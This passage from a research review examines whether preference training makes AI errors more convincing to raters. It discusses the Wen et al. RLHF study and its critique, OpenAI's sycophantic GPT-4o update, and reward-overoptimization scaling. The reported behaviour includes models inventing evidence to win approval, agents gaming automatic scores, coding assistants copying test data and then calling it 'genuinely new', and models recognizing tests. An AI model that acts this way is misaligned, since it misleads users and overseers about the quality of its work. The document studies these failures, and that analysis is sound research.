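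Leike is wary of depending on this kind of generalization. He grants that it has worked very well so far and wants to use it to make supervision cheaper. But he writes that a developer who stops evaluating what a model does and trusts it to generalize is "flying blind", because they may learn of a failure too late. He would rather people could still check each part of the work with assistance.

### Aims learned from people

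Belrose and Pope expect models to pick up human values rather than learn, as pessimists often imagine, to search for whatever their raters will wrongly accept. Nearly everyone in a society shares its basic values, and children learn them within a few years, so the values cannot be very complex. Developers also have much more influence over a model than parents have over a child, because they can inspect and change every number in the network and repeat an experiment thousands of times, resetting the model's memory each time.

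Belrose and Pope also argue that training would remove a secret plan against people. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, could dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it to improve performance directly. This is a reasonable reply to forecasts of sudden betrayal, because such a plan would not improve the score during training. The argument is weaker for raters' mistakes, because circuitry that exploits them does improve the score.

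Other objections are that an AI may know what people want without caring about it. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that an AI will easily predict what people want, but raises the concern that it will care about something that matches their wishes only in conditions like those of training, and that the match will fail as its abilities change. Like Christiano, Samin adds that an unrelated aim could survive training because a model pursuing it would still score well.

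In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the case assumes future AI will be trained much like today's language models. He expects powerful AI to be more like a brain, and a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process erasing it. Belrose replied that the arguments hold for almost any system whose parameters developers can optimize directly. Developers could also let a system keep learning during their experiments and see how it changed.

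Confidence in a related idea, that AI will turn out aligned by default, has grown over time. An early post, *Alignment By Default*, gave this about a 10% chance if developers kept doing whatever worked. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), written after several years of large language models, says its author is "fairly convinced" that models are coming to follow developers' intentions. It describes the models as "really nice and somewhat naive" and reports far less reward hacking than its author had expected from reinforcement learning.

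One of the essay's examples comes from tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. A model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade after colleagues passed on inside information and stressed how much they were relying on the model. It almost never made such trades when instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when instructions strongly encouraged them. The essay takes this as a sign that the model was trying to do what it thought people wanted, but a model seeking approval would behave in much the same way.

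A critic of the essay said he had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF. The model invented passages that looked like exactly what he wanted, and invented more when he asked for real ones. When the essay's author tried the same request, the free version immediately replied that it could not read the file. The paid version gave one short, genuine quotation, apparently from memory, and did not disclose that it could not read the file until he asked for more. The author called this a reliability problem, closer to fumbling than to strategic deception, but conceded that it shifted his view slightly.

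The gap depends less on whether the model meant to deceive than on whether its errors tend to look right. An invented quotation that fits the user's hopes is more likely to win approval than a random mistake. The behavior of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol in later tests also casts doubt on the essay's impression that every release reduces reward hacking.

If models do not seek out raters' weaknesses, more preference training should not by itself make their errors more convincing. The gap could still widen as people set harder tasks, so the best test is how often raters miss the model's errors on questions it gets wrong both before and after training, a measure Wen and colleagues used. A rise in that rate would count against this view, but not decisively, because a habit rewarded in training could also make errors more convincing.

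### Replacing unaided approval

Some optimists consider projections from unaided human ratings irrelevant because developers are already replacing some of those ratings with automatic checks and AI judges. Developers can also use signals from inside the model. *Alignment will happen by default* describes work by Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained simple detectors to recognize lies from a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for avoiding lies. Lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the detectors kept working throughout training without an update.

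*Alignment is not solved* gives a larger example from Anthropic, where one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Earlier that year, Leike was nervous enough about misbehaviour in models trained with heavy reinforcement learning to write an internal memo. He now says the memo "didn't age well", because fairly simple additions to the training data had large effects.

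Critics reply that developers will keep correcting the misbehaviour their tests detect, so a model will eventually pass the tests whether or not it is safe. Defenders accept that tests miss some misbehaviour but think the difference between observed and actual behaviour is limited. Leike's team tried to estimate one source of error by looking inside its models for signs that they recognized tests. The team removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests. The final model recognized them less often and behaved better, which makes the improvement more credible. But the audits measure misconduct, and a well-behaved model can still give wrong answers that its raters accept.

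AI agents can also game automatic scores. Anthropic asked agents to help a strong model learn from a weak teacher on mathematics and coding problems. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code and used the result instead. The researchers found and disqualified these entries, partly because they could still follow what the agents had done.

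The harder problem is work that no program can score. Suppose a program can check 80% of a model's work but not the other 20%, and both parts have a gap of 0.10. Better automatic checks cut the first gap to 0.01, while harder tasks raise the second to 0.30. The overall gap falls from 0.10 to 0.068, so a developer who looked only at the average would see progress even though the gap had tripled on the work where people most need good judgement.

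For research of this kind, Leike suggests that developers could write a scoring guide, train against it and revise it when models exploit it. They could also let models try many ideas, keep the promising results and have models repeat the most interesting ones several times. He adds that decisions about research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. A commenter on his essay objected that all the other work requires such judgement too. An agent that writes an ordinary analysis program must decide what to plot and which patterns to report, and people cannot recheck every choice. Repeating an experiment with the same model would not catch a bad choice that the model makes every time.

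Anthropic hopes that methods developed on easily scored tasks could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier ones. It also expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research, and warns that models may one day produce an "alien science" that people cannot verify. Replacing approval with other training signals should therefore close the gap quickly where reliable checks exist. Elsewhere the gap could follow any of the paths described so far. If it kept growing on hard-to-check tasks, the question of how fast approval and correctness diverge would still matter.

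### Good current models and uncertain successors

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would want after ideal reflection, but he still considers alignment unsolved. In one commenter's summary, his concern is that we don't yet have models smarter than people on which to test whether today's techniques still work. The commenter answers that progress has been smooth, and that today's capable and well-behaved models can monitor the next generation.

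Leike is more optimistic than Hubinger but shares much of this concern. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they no longer can, he expects improving a model to feel like raising its score on a test they cannot inspect or fully trust.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes. Similarly, the gap between approval and correctness could narrow while the total number of approved errors grows. If the share of outputs that are wrong but approved halved while people gave models four times as much important work, that number would double.

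## Whether preference training has already raised approval ahead of correctness

The forecasts above concern future models, but most assume that preference training can already make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF and checking their verdicts against the correct answers. Approval rose while correctness barely changed. Other researchers often cite this as a natural example of a model learning to mislead people, but a later re-examination of the code found that the training was less natural than they had assumed.

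### Judging a model before and after training

The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages from the QuALITY benchmark, which average about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between the correct answer and the most popular wrong one and writing an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. The second was the programming task described earlier, with problems from the APPS benchmark.

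Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 531 example answers for the reading task, and DeepSeek-Coder on the benchmark's own solutions for the programming task. They then used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise each model's reward. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The reading model had two separate training runs, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments about reading questions. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The programming run used the two-test reward described earlier, because there were too few human judgements to train a reward model.

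The raters for the reading questions were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, such as readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and programmers had ten.

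Raters did not know which model had produced an output, and no rater judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-level scale, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. Correct verdicts earned them more money. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| Before → after training | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
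|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by only 6 points while the miss rate rose by 24, partly because the miss rate covers only wrong answers, which were about half of the total, and partly because raters also rejected more correct answers. The gap between approval and correctness is the share of outputs that were wrong but approved minus the share that were correct but rejected. The raters' error rate is the sum of those two shares. If correctness stayed constant, the figures for the task-specific run imply that the share of wrong but approved outputs rose by about 11 points and the share of correct but rejected outputs by about 5. In the other two runs, almost all of the extra mistakes were wrong outputs that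 raters approved.

The error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Because about half of the answers were correct, an error rate that high means raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones. "Not sure" verdicts counted as disagreement, which may have inflated the number of rejected correct answers. Even so, if developers had then trained the model on these raters' approval, they would have pushed it toward wrong answers.

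Most of these changes are too large to be chance. The miss rates come from roughly 100 questions per comparison, so if the judgements were independent, the difference between two rates would have a standard error of about 7 points. The measured rises are 18 to 24 points. The approval figures are less certain, because their standard error, calculated the same way, is about 4 points, and a rise of 6 could be chance. The miss rates are noisy too. Both reading runs began from the same model, but its miss rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. The two comparisons covered different questions because each included only those the model got wrong both before and after training.

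Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters had produced the result. Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific reading run (p = 0.003), 76% in the general one (p = 0.003) and 90% in programming (p = 0.049). The programming result, with only ten raters, barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

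### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but it became better at inventing evidence that fitted its answer. In one case, the trained model was asked what redirecting money to open-access journals would do. It chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up economic statistics, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before training, the made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant or supported the other option. Raters also caught the untrained model starting an argument for one answer and finishing it for the other. The trained model did this less often.

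The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the rater rejected the untrained model's program even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who could not follow the code relied on a few simple tests. The model had learned to pass such tests, which is roughly what one would expect because its reward depended on nothing else.

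Wen and colleagues tried to detect such errors from their programming model's internal activity, using an improved version of an earlier detector, but did little better than guessing. The original detector had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, on a model that its makers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. One possible reason for the difference is that the programming model did not represent its programs as wrong, so there was nothing to detect. If so, methods that catch deliberate deception may not help with errors that merely happen to look right.

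### Training on correctness instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The miss rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

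In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the explanations were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. A correct answer with a bad explanation can lose approval, and preference training would penalize it. In the programming task, by contrast, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth more closely.

This comparison rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning makes errors more convincing no matter what it rewards. It also shows that the training code worked, because correctness could improve. But it does not show what was wrong with the imperfect rewards. They may have contained the raters' own mistakes, as the pessimists' argument requires, or some other defect that real raters do not share.

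### Stories that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in ICLR Blogposts that when they reran the original code for the reading task, the reward rose and correctness fell slightly, as before. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. A model that always gives the same letter scores about 50% on two-option questions, regardless of its ability. The starting model that Wen and colleagues published already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

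The cause seems to be missing information. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so the endings of some stories had to be cut, but the code shortened them to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each shortened story with the original and judge whether it still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories insufficient, according to *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the fuller version of their article on the web forum LessWrong. GPT-4o may have misjudged some stories, though it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly when it had the full story.

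The reward models had even less information. They received the question, both options, and the trained model's answer and argument, but none of the story, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The model being trained usually could not work out the answer and was likely to earn little extra reward when it did, but it could still raise its score by arguing well.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions that the reward models saw none of the story. A table of training data in the paper's appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see the beginning. Readers therefore had no way to tell that the reward models' inputs really lacked it.

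The programming run had similar but milder problems. Its code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Such a limit favors dense code, which could partly explain why the model's programs became harder to read. Still, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws accounted for most of the programming effect.

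### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, making several changes. They gave both the reward model and the model being trained the full story, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which could take in more text. They had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and adjusted several training settings. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

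This is good evidence that the original result depends on its setup, because training made the model more accurate when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it. But it is weaker evidence about the gap between approval and correctness, because no people judged the new answers, and a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot.

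With 72% of the rerun's answers correct, raters would have wrongly approved 28% of all answers even if they had missed every error. That is less than in the original run, where half of the answers were wrong and raters missed 70% of those errors, wrongly approving about 35% of the total. But before the original training, they wrongly approved only about 22%. The rerun would have exceeded that figure if raters had missed more than about four fifths of its errors.

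The changed prompts make the result harder to interpret. They describe an outside check that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, and they instruct the reward model not to rely on quotations that fail it. Invented evidence was one of the main ways the original model misled people. Many real raters have no such check, so the rerun may be unusually favourable to honesty, just as the original was unusually unfavourable to it.

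Chandna and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the missing stories by again shortening the stories and hiding them from the reward model, while keeping Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose and correctness fell, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with the article's summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information. Either the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and the researchers did not test them separately. They say each run took eight high-end processors about three days and that their academic budget was tight.

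The paper's definition of reward hacking is also too narrow for this question, because it requires correctness to fall. If the reward rises while correctness stays at chance, the model may be learning to sound better without becoming more accurate, and approval would then get ahead of correctness. Only human raters could have shown whether that happened in the run with shortened stories.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reading experiment or train a new programming model. For programming, they only checked how much text the code had cut and confirmed that the starting model's accuracy (35%) was similar to the original. Their criticism of the task-specific run is still strong, because that run's reward model did not have the story when it was trained on human verdicts or when it scored the new answers.

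### The original authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original authors stand by their main claim. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate weak supervision, but did not intend the model to deceive people. They did not instruct it to deceive, show it examples of deception, or reward deception as such. They argue that if using any exploitable reward counted as a deliberate attempt to produce misbehaviour, so would using any reward model trained on human preferences.

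They also defend the set-up as realistic, because popular training software often shortens long inputs and many companies cannot afford to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories can. They say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text. They point out that earlier experiments also used judges who could not read the whole story.

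The first part of the reply is fair, because nobody told the model to mislead anyone and the reward did not specify the methods that misled people. But the critics mainly dispute that the training was standard. A developer who wanted accurate answers about documents would not knowingly hide most of each document from the model and all of it from the grader.

The comparison with hurried people is less convincing. The raters in this experiment had the passage on their screen for three minutes, so they could search it for a quotation or skim the relevant part, which the reward model could not do. Judges in the earlier experiments often had help too, such as two models arguing opposite sides or a tool that verified quotations. A reward model with less information than the raters it represents will reward errors that they might have caught.

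The reply also calls the work a model organism, AI safety researchers' term for a model deliberately given a harmful trait to study it. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its training as ordinary, in contrast to such artificial experiments, and that later papers had cited it on that basis. The original authors concede that intent is "a spectrum" and that people can disagree about where their experiment falls.

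### What the experiment still supports

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the measurements of human judgement, and none of their criticisms suggests that the raters' verdicts were recorded or scored incorrectly. People who had the passage in front of them approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, up from less than half before training. However the model learned to argue for wrong answers, its arguments persuaded people who had a financial reason to resist them.

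The experiment also supports the claim that if the reward cannot distinguish right from wrong, and a model can raise its score by becoming more convincing, it may become more convincing to people, not just to the reward model. The model might instead have learned to produce outputs that scored well but looked absurd to people.

The reading task now provides much less support for the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The miss rates of 65% and 70% come from a setup in which the model usually lacked the information to answer and the reward model always lacked the information to check. They are poor estimates of what happens when a developer gives both models the information they need. They may be more relevant to questions whose answers nobody can check, where even a good reward model would have no source text to use, although withholding an available answer only crudely imitates that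 situation.

The programming result is more credible, since the model usually saw the whole problem and the reward reflected how raters really behaved. It also shows the largest rise in approval. But it has the weakest statistical support of the three, and its reward was based on two easy tests, which is unusual because developers with a full set of tests would normally use them. The appendix shows that using the full set largely prevents the problem, so the result applies best to programs whose tests are too simple to check them properly.

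### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

One well-documented failure in a commercial product involved ordinary users instead of hired raters. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' clicks.

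Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the existing version. These tests, which measure clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, seemed to show that people liked the new model. It also did well on the company's automated evaluations. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none specifically reported sycophancy, and no evaluation at that stage measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

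OpenAI had thus used the same kind of signal to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. Users who clicked thumbs-up on agreeable answers could teach a model to be agreeable, and other users with the same preference could then approve the result. Testing with more users would not have solved this, because it would have measured the same preference more precisely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

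Wen and colleagues had warned that developers might miss misleading behaviour when they inspect a few outputs, because developers are human, as raters are. At OpenAI, the people who inspected outputs by hand came closest to noticing the problem, but the company gave more weight to the aggregate figures than to their doubts.

The episode shows that approval can mislead a large developer about whether a model has improved. OpenAI gives no rates of approval or correctness, so the episode does not measure the gap between them. It also does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked good alone may have caused the problem together. Sycophancy is also broader than error, since a model can encourage a reckless plan without stating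 anything false.

The speed of the correction supports the optimistic view. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, had decided by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, and began restoring the old version on Monday. But flattery is easier to notice than a confident factual error, and screenshots of it are easy to share. Failures become public only when people notice them, so the public ones are little evidence of how common unnoticed failures are.

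OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users reacted well. Both measures would reduce its reliance on approval.

### Coding assistants that copied the test

More recent evidence from coding assistants differs in that the misleading signal is often a test score. In August 2026, a developer described asking an assistant to improve a program that used a language model to label messages as spam or legitimate. The model's instructions included a few labelled examples. The developer asked for new and varied ones, but the assistant copied in some of the test messages that the program had been getting wrong. The score improved, but much of the improvement came from the program having seen the answers. When the developer objected, the assistant did it again in a way that was harder to spot.

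The developer then reproduced the situation with four models, running each 20 times. In each run, the developer gave the model the instructions and the test messages and asked for about ten more examples. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message, although Sonnet 5 sometimes closely imitated the pattern of one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro copied at least one in 11 runs, and Alibaba's Qwen3-coder did so in 15. Gemini disclosed the copying in 2 of its 11 runs, and Qwen3-coder never did.

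A second message complained that some of the examples looked identical to the test messages and asked for new ones. Gemini then copied again in 1 of its 11 cases, and Qwen3-coder in 4 of its 15. In one response, the assistant called the examples "genuinely new" but still included the test messages. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 received the same complaint although they had copied nothing, and neither disputed it in any run. Leaving a false complaint uncorrected is also a small failure of accuracy, and a user who had not compared the lists would probably approve of it.

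These incidents resemble the unfinished work that Greenblatt described, but anyone can count them. The counts are small and come from a single task. A model that copied nothing in 20 runs could have a true copying rate of up to about 14%. The models were also not the newest available.

The developer did not measure how far the test score overstated the program's real performance. Measuring this would require running each modified program on both the original test messages and a fresh set. The difference between the two scores would approximate the gap between approval and correctness for a user who judges the work by its test score. The developer proposes building similar pairs of scores for many ordinary tasks, one that a model can game and one that it cannot easily game.

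The experiment also cannot show that preference training caused the copying. All four models were finished products, with no version from before that training for comparison. Developers also train coding models heavily on automatic tests, which could teach a model to do whatever makes a test pass. The results do show that some widely used models produce work that looks better than it is, while others given the same task do not.

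### Why the evidence gives no rate of growth

Wen and colleagues found that the miss rate rose by 18 to 24 points after training, but their before-and-after comparison shows only how much one training run changed one model. It doesn't give a rate per unit of capability or time. If raters had also judged versions of the model saved during training, the results could have shown whether the miss rate was levelling off or still climbing at the end. That would have measured how the miss rate changes with optimization pressure, but not with model size.

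Wen and colleagues' results at 7 billion parameters leave open how much the same training would raise a larger model's miss rate with the same raters. The rate could rise from, say, 60% to 70% if the model's errors were already convincing and training added little, or from 40% to 80% if the model was better at learning what convinces people. The rerun with Llama 3.1 can't serve as a second measurement, because it changed much more than the model and included no human raters.

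It is also uncertain how capable a model must be before approval and correctness begin to diverge. The reading model was close to guessing, at about 52% on questions with two options, and although its raters were hurried, there is no sign that it knew more than they did. A model therefore does not need superior knowledge to mislead people, at least when they have little time and its training rewards convincing arguments. Leike's claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one suggests that the gap should open late. Taken at face value, this result counts against that claim, but only weakly, because the reward model had no means of checking.

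To measure how fast the gap between approval and correctness changes with model size, researchers would need to repeat the same comparison at several sizes. They would need to keep the raters, questions and amount of training constant, and give both the model and its grader enough information to find the truth.

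## Whether the gap grows with model size

None of the existing comparisons fully matches the design just described, in which only the model's size changes. The studies that used human judges compared models that differed in training as well as size. Other studies controlled the training more closely but replaced the human judges with a formula or another model. The results conflict, largely because the studies measure different things.

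### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) came closest to that design in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The smallest had 350 million parameters, and the largest with a published size had 176 billion. All of these models are now old, so the results don't describe current systems.

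The models differed in size, amount of training data, and whether developers had added instruction tuning, human feedback or safety filtering, which the paper calls shaping. In the GPT series, size and shaping changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 comes from size. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models exist in matched versions with and without shaping, which allows a cleaner comparison. But only the LLaMA pairs involve RLHF, because BLOOM's developers fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks instead.

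Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions and transforming information, such as rewriting an agenda. They worded each kind of task in 15 ways. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by estimating the percentage of people who would fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) scores 97. They sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers are refusals and other replies that don't address the question.

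Larger and more heavily shaped models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided questions less often and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. As a group, shaped models were wrong more often than unshaped ones. Among the shaped models, the most powerful in each family gave the most correct answers but no fewer wrong ones than the others.

This change can widen the gap between approval and correctness even if raters judge each answer as well as before, because people have little reason to approve a refusal. Let c, a and i be the shares of correct, avoidant and incorrect answers, with h and m the hit rate and miss rate as before. If raters approve none of the refusals, then

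gap = i·m − c·(1 − h)

In the invented example below, raters have the same error rates for both models (h = 0.95 and m = 0.25), but the later model rarely refuses.

| Invented example | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Avoidant | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Incorrect | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Approval | 0.335 | 0.658 |
| Gap | 0.035 | 0.058 |
| Wrong answers among those approved | 15% | 13% |

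The gap grows by almost two thirds, although an approved answer is slightly less likely to be wrong. If refusals count as wrong outputs, the miss rate also triples, from 7% to 22%, but only because the later model has stopped declining to answer. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that its errors were more convincing. Developers could reverse much of the gap's growth by training models to admit ignorance, which would not require better raters.

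### Which errors people accepted

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*. They recognized when a task was hard but still often accepted wrong answers to it, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a news release from Universitat Politècnica de València, where most of the researchers work.

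These rates support a claim about difficulty, not about model size. Zhou and colleagues plotted the human verdicts against question difficulty, and did not establish that people accepted more errors from larger models than from smaller ones. They found no level of difficulty, even among easy questions, where either the models made no errors or people reliably caught them.

The mix of easy and hard errors could still change with model size. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Suppose raters miss 15% of errors on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and a model makes 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones. The raters miss 35% of the errors overall. If the next model fixes half of the hard errors and none of the easy ones, the miss rate falls to about 32%, even though the raters are no better. If users then give the new model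 harder questions, the rate goes back up. Zhou and colleagues held the questions constant, so their results leave out this shift to harder questions, which pessimists expect to matter most.

According to the news release, newer models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed on tasks people consider easy and answered when they should have abstained. Both models date from 2024, and neither result involves people judging the answers. The trend towards answering everything may have been partly deliberate, since Zhou and colleagues note that some developers aimed to build models that were "never evasive".

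### Optimizing against a flawed judge

Another way to study size is to test whether larger language models exploit the same flawed judge faster. Gao and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, in which a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "gold" scores and smaller reward models served as the flawed judges.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures optimization pressure by how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimized and original models assign to the optimized model's outputs. It is the average logarithm of their ratio, so it is zero if the model has not changed. The distance d in the paper's formulas is the square root of this divergence. When a system picks the best of n sampled answers instead of training the model, the divergence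 is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives about 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10.

The gold score R, measured relative to the starting model, followed a different curve for each method:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β how quickly they shrink. Both values differ by method. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

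For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Halving β doubles both the peak score, to 2.5, and the distance at which it occurs, to d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), so even a small drop in β can move it to a much larger d. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

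As the small reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, so the language model could go further before its gold score declined. The size of the language model hardly affected when the decline began, in a comparison of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters that used a 12-million-parameter reward model. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model looked similar. The larger language model moved a shorter distance in the same number of training steps. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger model may start out better at imitating good human answers without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

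If this carried over to people, the gap would depend mainly on the quality of the judge. A more capable model would not widen the gap faster unless it also received more training or harder tasks. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that testing two model sizes cannot rule out a trend. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and they warn that the formulas may break down once models can do so.

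The experiment also left out errors in the human judgements, because the gold model was trained on those judgements. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The experiment bears on correctness only by analogy, with the small reward model standing in for the fallible rater and the gold model for the truth.

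### Random and systematic errors in the judge

The shape of the curves gives some information about which errors do the damage. Suppose the judge's score equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Random noise therefore makes optimization wasteful, but true quality never falls as the score rises.

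The gold score did fall, so the small reward models must have had errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute these mainly to outputs unlike those the reward models were trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its examples, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This supports the pessimists' view that systematic mistakes matter more than random ones. It also suggests that collecting fresh judgements on the model's new outputs would help. If developers split the same distance d into k rounds, each with a retrained reward model, and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail for large k. The prediction also depends on the fresh judgements being right, which is in doubt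 when people cannot see the errors.

Which flaws a model exploits depends on more than the size of the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's choices between answers instead of a gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in d, the square root of that divergence, did about as well. Smaller models, and models that had moved less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. For these features, the trend counts against the view that the gap grows with model size. Larger models may have been better at the task, or they may have relied on subtler features that a judge is less likely to notice. The result fits both explanations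 because there was no measure of correctness separate from GPT-4's preferences.

### How much more rating data helps

If the quality of the judge matters most, collecting more ratings might help developers keep up, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), found sharply diminishing returns. In September 2026 they updated Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and training reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score the system reached with each reward model.

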